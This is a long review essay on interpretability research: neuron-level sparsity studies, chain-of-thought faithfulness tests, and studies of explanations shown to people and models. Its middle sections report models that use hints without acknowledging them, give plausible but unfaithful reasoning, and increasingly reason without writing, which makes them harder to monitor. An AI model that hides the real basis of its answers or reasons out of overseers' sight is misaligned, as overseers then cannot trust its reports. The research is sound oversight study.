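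Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on what the model can no longer do. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that researchers who report such increases on an ordinary scale make the damage from autoencoders look smaller than it is. Bushnaq prefers to ask how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. For example, if training with ten times as much computation had lowered a model's loss from 2.06 to 2.00, a 2.9% increase would undo the entire gain. The damage may be harder to see in larger models. Bushnaq suggests that 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on their model's capabilities as modest, but the loss alone can't show that the weak activations are unnecessary.

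Next they counted each neuron's roles without relying on a rater to judge which topics belong together. For each context, they traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. They then grouped similar connection patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that produced nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, and the rest had only a few modes. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

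Counting modes is more objective than comparing topics, because two texts that look unrelated to a person can activate the same connections. It still requires judgement, since someone must decide how similar two patterns have to be to count as one mode.

Finally, research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages used for comparison were random text. A vague description can easily pass this test, since "places in the western United States" would usually separate passages about Colorado from random ones. Heap and colleagues had also found that scores of this general kind could be similar for features of trained and random networks.

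Simulation is a harder test, because the judge model had to predict the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Ablating the neuron raised the loss, and the predictions undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.0058. To score well, a description has to be precise enough for the judge to predict activations that the rest of the network can use.

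The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions evidently identify something that drives the neurons. But this test can't show that a description is complete. An agent that had identified only Colorado as a trigger could write a passage that strongly activated the Colorado neuron without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

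### Judging a neuron by its output

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, so evidence from other groups is especially useful. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

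Most earlier studies described a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a research programme at Anthropic, also looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. The two subjects are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

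They read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a vector from inside the model into a list of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector would change if each number in another changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to estimate how a change in a middle layer usually affects the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions are very noisy and distort the average. They reduced the problem by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate table to each group and giving little weight to the groups that produced bad readings.

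Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured a share of cases, not of neurons, so the result doesn't imply that 99% of neurons are interpretable. Even an output that doesn't combine two concepts might not express any concept that people recognise. A neuron can also avoid combining unrelated concepts in its output and still count as polysemantic by its inputs, as the "John" neuron does.

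They also tested two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so the same output might mean something different at another depth. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The other objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone could still tell how the model recalled it.

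A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tried using neurons for safety work. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. These results are better evidence than a percentage of what the descriptions are useful for, and they suggest that neurons are better for changing a model's behaviour than for detecting harmful text.

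Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a neuron-based analysis can be as sparse as one based on sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. This weakens a major argument for autoencoders, that only a learned dictionary would describe activations with few active parts.

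Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects on theoretical grounds to find compression like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons across 32 layers all write to a stream that holds 4,096 numbers at each position, so space is much scarcer in the stream. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is correct, the theory that led researchers to autoencoders could hold for the residual stream but not for the neurons.

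*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires that a basic unit describe the model's activity accurately and stay stable when the text changes, and finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both conditions. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a project of about 20 hours on Gemma-2-2B, found neurons that were active above its threshold 10% to 25% of the time and seemed polysemantic. When it analyzed only the neurons in the same model that most influenced the answer, however, it often found stable roles, such as keeping track of a person or thing in the text.

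### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it measured how many of the strongest neurons must be kept on each token to hold the increase in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each feed-forward network.

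Larger dense models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures are consistent because the largest model has many more neurons to begin with:

14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons in the smallest model

286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1,330,000 neurons in the largest

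The total grew by a factor of 36, while the share shrank to 57% of its earlier value. Multiplying 36 by 0.57 gives an increase of about 20 times in the neurons that matter for one token. The same happened in the other dense families, though they cover narrower ranges of size:

| Family | Increase in model size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
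| Qwen3 | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A model can therefore become sparser and harder to read at the same time. At ten seconds per description, a person would need about 39 hours to read about every neuron needed for one token in the smallest Gemma model, and 33 days without a break in the largest. The share of neurons needed indicates how selective they are, but the work of explaining a token depends on their number if the explanation has to mention them all. For many purposes it wouldn't have to. An explanation of verb agreement, for example, could focus on the hundred neurons that control it.

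The group also questions how Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity, because they left the shared expert intact and didn't count its neurons. With the shared expert included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The 18% is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit on loss. By this measure the model is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

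A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, the neurons in that expert will respond to few distinct tokens partly because they receive few. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the criticism may not apply there because that model's router depends much less on which token it is handling.

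None of this tests whether 90% of poles have one main function, because the number of neurons a model uses at once doesn't determine whether anyone can describe what each one does.

### Unfamiliar texts

All of these measurements depend on the texts researchers give the model. Percentiles do too, because a neuron's 97th percentile may differ between encyclopedia articles and computer code. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

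testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that it is especially serious for safety. Researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to find harmful behaviour that nobody had anticipated, including in situations unlike a model's training data. Descriptions that work on familiar text may be least reliable there. The post proposes testing them on new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely. It also suggests the instructions that developers give their models, and prompts designed to get past safety training. An explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than someone who simply reads the prompt.

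The test by Tigges and colleagues answers part of this objection, because their agents wrote text that produced stronger activations than any in a very large collection of existing text. But the agents were looking for more of what the description already mentioned, so they were unlikely to find a role it left out.

Rare roles also have little effect on the percentages. A neuron can still count as having one main role if a second role appears once in every 10,000 activations. This describes the neuron's ordinary behaviour reasonably well, but it shouldn't reassure someone who is worried about the rare role.

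### What a percentage of interpretable neurons measures

A percentage of interpretable neurons is the share of a model's neurons or poles that someone could describe briefly, using certain tools and texts, to a chosen standard. It counts every neuron or pole equally, although some affect the output much more than others. In a network of 100 neurons, for example, 97 might have clear descriptions and each contribute 0.5% of the total effect. The other three would contribute 51.5%, so someone could understand 97% of the neurons but less than half of the total effect.

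Even a small unexplained share can include many poles. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000.

In the public argument over Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. His figure and Cammarata's could both be right if descriptions of individual neurons don't explain most of how the neurons work together, and Cammarata agrees that it is unclear how much combinations matter. But "inner workings" have no obvious unit, so Hilton's figure is even less well defined than Cammarata's, and the two are hard to compare. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting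 but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also objected that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now. The November studies support the view that many neurons have roles people can describe, with evidence from interventions on the models as well as from examples. They don't confirm the 90% figure, because each measured something else.

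The dispute over thresholds supports only the weak form of the method-relative thesis. "Responds to the *Titanic*" and "responds to the *Titanic*, other voyages and steam engines" describe the same neuron at different strengths of activation, and both can be true. Evidence for the strong form would be two descriptions that contradict each other about the same activations but pass the same tests. The graded thesis is better supported, since a description that restores 73% of what a simulation could restore is incomplete but clearly useful.

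inneratom-ai may soon test Cammarata's 90% claim directly. It has promised a study in which it will label neurons, and has invited Goodfire to point out mistakes in its first post. Neither that post nor the one about test texts has yet drawn a reply on LessWrong, the forum where both appeared. The labelling study will be most informative if the group fixes its thresholds in advance and reports results for whole neurons as well as poles. Labelling GPT-2 XL by the same rules would also show how much of the rise since 2023 comes from the models and how much from the way people count interpretable neurons.

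## Written reasoning that anyone can read

Interpreting circuits, features and neurons takes specialist training. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who reads the language can follow this explanation, called a chain of thought (CoT). *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

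A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the model can continue from there. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. Their written reasoning can therefore help produce the answer, whereas a description of a neuron has no effect on what the neuron does.

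### Readable, causal and complete

A reasoning text is readable if its audience can follow it, causal if the answer depends on the steps in it, and complete if it includes every important influence on the answer. Researchers use "faithful" to mean either causal or complete, which makes their results hard to compare.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines one such measure, based on how much a model depends on its written reasoning. A model that can do a sum without writing anything will probably give the same answer after someone deletes the written steps, so those steps may be readable and correct without having caused the answer.

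A text can also be convincing without giving the real reason for an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and the arguments leave out whatever inclined the model to say yes both times.

Completeness is harder to test, because nobody has a list of everything that influenced an answer. So researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

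### The hint test

The standard version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

A typical hint is "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." Other hints put the answer in a data tag, in code that supposedly grades the test, or in a statement that the model chose it in an earlier conversation.

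Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, did so 39% of the time. These rates were low, but higher than those of older models. Chua and Evans (2025) used a different set of cues in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

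Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 questions to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Five kinds of written hint made 498 × 12 × 5 = 29,880 runs. The model switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them, and a judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those:

acknowledgement rate = 7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

The rates count only runs in which the hint changed the answer, because otherwise the model has no influence to acknowledge. Individual models acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to model size. The kind of hint mattered more than size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints about their own supposed earlier answer.

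Anthropic had stopped relying on the test by then because its newer models seemed to ignore hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, reran the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some hints. They acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

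Part of that gap comes from the test itself. The test counts a correct hint only when the model got the question wrong the first time, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without any hint. In those cases, the test wrongly counts the hint as an unacknowledged influence. The gap fell to 19 points when the project dropped questions that the model answered correctly without a hint in any of five further attempts.

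The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of these models' reasoning, as Anthropic and Google do for their newest models, so the full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summary left out.

### What the percentage depends on

The scoring method also affects the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 texts for faithfulness in three ways. A search for set phrases gave 74.4%, the same search followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, at 68.3%.

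The methods' results differed most for the professor's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the argument depended on it. A text might mention the professor's view and then argue for the same option on other grounds. Its reader would learn that there was a hint, but not that the hint had changed the answer. Because the methods measure different things, their different percentages aren't incompatible explanations of the model.

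Judge models can give different results even with identical instructions. In the Redwood project, Claude 3 Opus found far less acknowledgement in R1's texts than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did. This may partly explain why the project couldn't reproduce Anthropic's figures for R1. Such variation also makes small differences between published rates nearly meaningless.

Someone who reads only a model's final answer also gets a much less complete explanation than someone who reads its reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers.

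Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete texts with unfaithful ones. A model does many computations in parallel, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Giving models larger computing budgets also made them mention hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

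This is right about what an unmentioned hint can prove. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for option B, and that argument may then have produced the answer. The text would then be a cause of the answer but an incomplete explanation of it. The omission can still be serious, because if the hint determined the answer, a reader who wants to know why the model chose B would be badly misled.

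### When the model has to write its steps down

A model can use a professor's opinion without mentioning it. If an influence takes a lot of reasoning to use, the model may have to do that reasoning in the text. On this view, the hint test finds so many omissions because its hints are easy to use.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed on all ten previous attempts, along with clues that gave away the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than a choice of four options, so the models were unlikely to guess them. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to work out. For one, the model had to count the 54 characters in a Latin phrase and add 4,002 to get the answer, 4,056.

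METR first measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing. It then looked at 21,272 runs with clues that a model could use only by writing. In just three of those runs, the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

That result uses what METR calls relaxed faithfulness, which accepts either the steps or an acknowledgement. Strict faithfulness requires the acknowledgement. METR illustrates the difference with invented texts about a clue in an image that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

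| Where the text says the answer came from | Shows the calculation | Strictly faithful | Faithful in the relaxed sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dream about multiplying 8 by 2, then adding 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| An image that seems to indicate 23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Divine inspiration | No | No | No |

The dream text shows how the model calculated 23 but is wrong about where the numbers came from. Models often failed the strict standard even on complex clues. METR's result is therefore good evidence that hard steps appear in the text, but much weaker evidence that the text gives the model's reasons for taking them. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

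In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5. The harder hints were small puzzles, such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", counting A as 0. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. When given simple hints, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint up to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that option with no hint. The difference was at most 5 points with the puzzles.

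Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to solve the puzzles silently, or may have been less inclined to. Models also differ in how much they need to write. Most had to write out their work to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Even when models could solve a puzzle silently, they usually wrote out the solution. Some of the reasoning people can read is therefore there only because models are in the habit of writing it, and different training could change that habit.

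Models can also answer increasingly difficult questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff stopped models from writing any reasoning and found that GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes a test of mathematics without written steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve problems that would take them about 6, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The questions differ from those of Ward and colleagues, so the times aren't directly comparable with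 theirs. But at one doubling a year, going from 6 to 40 minutes would take almost three years.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. Hashim describes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it has to write. OpenAI replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. The argument from hard tasks still holds for tasks a model can't do without writing, but there are fewer of those with each new generation.

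### Reasoning that people can't follow

Even when a model needs to write out its steps, people may not be able to read them. OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who reads such texts for a living, estimates that the odd recurring words have roughly their usual English meaning about a third of the time (Techno 之王, *人类，越来越难理解AI*, 2026).

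Schoen compares the wording to hasty notes on a phone. A contributor to the discussion in *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that it is useful shorthand, since efficient notes wouldn't repeat a word several times in a row. The contributor thinks the style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human writing. If the wording is shorthand, it affects the answers even though people can't read it, but if the style drifted, the strange words may do nothing. Deleting them and checking whether the answers get worse would help decide between these explanations.

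One study found that many of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts were illegible, but this was probably because the company running the model had set it up badly. When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with R1 on another company's servers, the share of highly illegible texts fell from 20.3% to zero, and R1 got more questions right. The original study's author accepted that the criticism undermined some of its conclusions.

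In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) give better evidence that useful reasoning can be hard to read. They trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text, and three became most accurate with R1's texts. Yet people rated those texts the least interpretable of the four kinds they saw. Short, verifiably correct texts generated by an algorithm were rated the most interpretable but were among the least useful for training. These results show that R1's texts are useful for training other models, but not how much R1's own answers depend on them.

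Readability also depends on the reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) judge a reasoning text by whether a weaker model can continue from it. A text could pass that test even if most people found it exhausting to read.

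## The same model explained to researchers, non-experts and other models

The best evidence that interpretability depends on the audience would be finding that one explanation works better than another for some people but worse for others. Few experiments have looked for this directly, but several have given explanations of models to people with different backgrounds or to other models.

### Research tools for people without training

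Most tools for inspecting language models are designed for users who can program and know the field. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that lets people without this background use two standard techniques, the logit lens and activation patching, on large models with published weights.

A language model normally converts its running total into token scores only after the last layer. The logit lens does this after every layer to show which token the model would pick if it stopped there. In one example, the prompt to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". When applied to the activation at "Tower" after layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This reading is only approximate, since the model may never use what the lens displays and may use information that never appears among the top tokens.

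Activation patching tests which activations affect the model's answer. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user runs that prompt again, but replaces one activation with the activation from the same layer when the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the other answer in this context. The information might also be stored elsewhere, and the answers to a different pair of prompts might depend on a different place in the model.

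Before building the website, the researchers held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through a programming notebook. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of interesting behaviour with their own prompts. One student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This was a possible trace of a gender stereotype, but the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from it. Several students wanted to test whether the model used what they saw, so the researchers added patching.

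Some students became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. They had been the most confident beforehand, and they were making competent observations, so Lincroft and colleagues think they had become more realistic.

On the website, a grid shows the top token for each layer and position, and users patch by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions.

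| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the material, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 35% | 10% |

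The difference in correct answers was −1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. Transformer Explainer might therefore be better by almost three questions, or PatchLens by a third of a question. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.20 questions or more, so it doesn't show that the tools teach equally well. But a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely, at least on these questions.

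Factors other than how well the tools teach may explain some of the gap. The answers to one question all mentioned the model's "weights", a term the PatchLens tutorial doesn't use, and without that question the gap shrinks to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI to begin with. Nobody took the test before using a tool, so the scores can't show how much anyone learned. The questions covered only what both tools could teach, so nobody had to interpret a patching experiment.

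The difference in prompts is much clearer, though the design of the tools explains part of it. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. PatchLens users often kept the form of a question from the tutorial and changed its content. For instance, the tutorial uses a prompt about a favourite colour mentioned "earlier" to show that the model's only input is the prompt. One person rewrote it to ask about a favourite pet. Such experiments are a step towards understanding a model, but they don't show that people interpreted the results correctly.

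The study compared two explanations for one audience, non-experts. Finding a reversal would require giving both tools to researchers as well.

### Students, doctors and lay people

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) compared people with different amounts of experience. The paper's website, ELIA, runs three analyses of a language model with seven billion weights. These show which input words influenced the output, what kind of task the prompt resembles, and how features affect one another in a circuit graph. A second AI model turns the charts into ordinary prose.

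Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the site and answered three questions about each analysis. Novices in language models got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

The small differences are consistent with good presentation narrowing the gap between audiences, but the test was so easy that a gap could hardly have appeared. The novices missed less than half a question out of nine on average. All the participants studied computer science, and they often relied on the person running the session for context. Nobody used the charts without the written explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. ELIA's automatic checks also didn't confirm some of the claims in the explanations, including 9 of 68 about one method for scoring input words, so a reader who understands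 an explanation perfectly may still be wrong about the model.

Audiences can also want different things from an explanation. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, showed five lay people and two doctors explanations of a program that predicts liver disease, which is not a language model. The basic explanation was a chart made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. A second version added a generic description by ChatGPT, and a third gave ChatGPT background information so that it could explain the blood tests in context. Participants rated how understandable each version was, from 1 to 5:

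| | Chart only | Chart and generic text | Chart and contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

In interviews, the laypeople valued the added context, while the doctors could read the chart unaided and preferred something short. Yet both groups ranked the three versions in the same order, so even this study doesn't show the ranking reversing between audiences. The study is far too small to settle the question.

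*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier research, found broader differences in what people ask for. Subject experts wanted systems to explain their statistical procedures, data analysis experts wanted control over every step, and crowd workers wanted evidence for the system's recommendations. These differences may come from people's goals as much as from their knowledge, as Zhou and Danks would expect.

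### Confidence without better predictions

Ratings like those of the doctors and lay people measure how well people feel they understand, which can differ from how well they actually understand. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

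Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and used the comparison to infer how GPT-4 would judge police officers. Hong and Roth use the case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can distract people when it doesn't determine the model's answer.

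Other research suggests the same. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a study in which people rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), explanations that people found easy conveyed their explicit content better, but also led people to more wrong conclusions about what the explanations left unspecified. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), one study found that AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. The lay people's higher ratings in the liver study might therefore partly reflect an illusion of understanding, since nobody tested whether they could predict what the program would do.

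*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates how understandable an explanation seems from how much it helps people and how faithful it is to the model. Sun argues that no single measure or form of explanation is enough for every use.

### Models as test subjects

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to make the predictions instead. This is called automated simulatability. The predictor sees a question and the studied model's answer, then predicts that model's answer to a similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it:

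simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because a predictor may already do well without any explanation. A predictor that starts at 90% also has less room to improve than one that starts at 60%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

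If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Researchers tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about people with slightly different characteristics. For example, a model might judge whether each of two patients has heart disease. Averaged over five predictors, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

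Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from models with no access to the studied model's internal workings still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a model's ability to report its own reasoning.

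A finding from September 2026 raises a more basic problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of programs that classify texts, for instance by the author's emotion or the occupation in a biography. They chose test texts so that each program was right on half and wrong on half. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore match the program 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the program's mistakes:

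0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The predictors had seen no explanations and no examples of the program's behaviour, and adding explanations usually changed their predictions little. Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictors mostly classify the texts themselves, using what they already know about the task. In one comparison, two methods both scored 0.712, although one described the category "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" and the other used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

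Researchers had tried to block this shortcut by giving the categories meaningless names such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method of its kind, although it contained nothing about how the program worked.

These results don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. Explanations helped more on a difficult emotion-recognition task, where the predictors did worse on their own. The predictors also had at most 15 billion weights and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better. Mayne and colleagues subtract what a predictor can achieve without an explanation, so they don't credit the explanation for it. But a small gain could still mean either that the explanation was uninformative or that the predictor didn't use it.

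Predictions by models are also a poor substitute for predictions by people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The scoring may explain part of this difference. On one type of yes/no question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time before it was given explanations, which is worse than chance and suggests that it often didn't guess. Model and human predictions on the same questions matched about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two series of coin tosses.

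Style may also matter less to models than to people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations as more fluent prose helped a model only very slightly, while sentences with more useful information helped it more.

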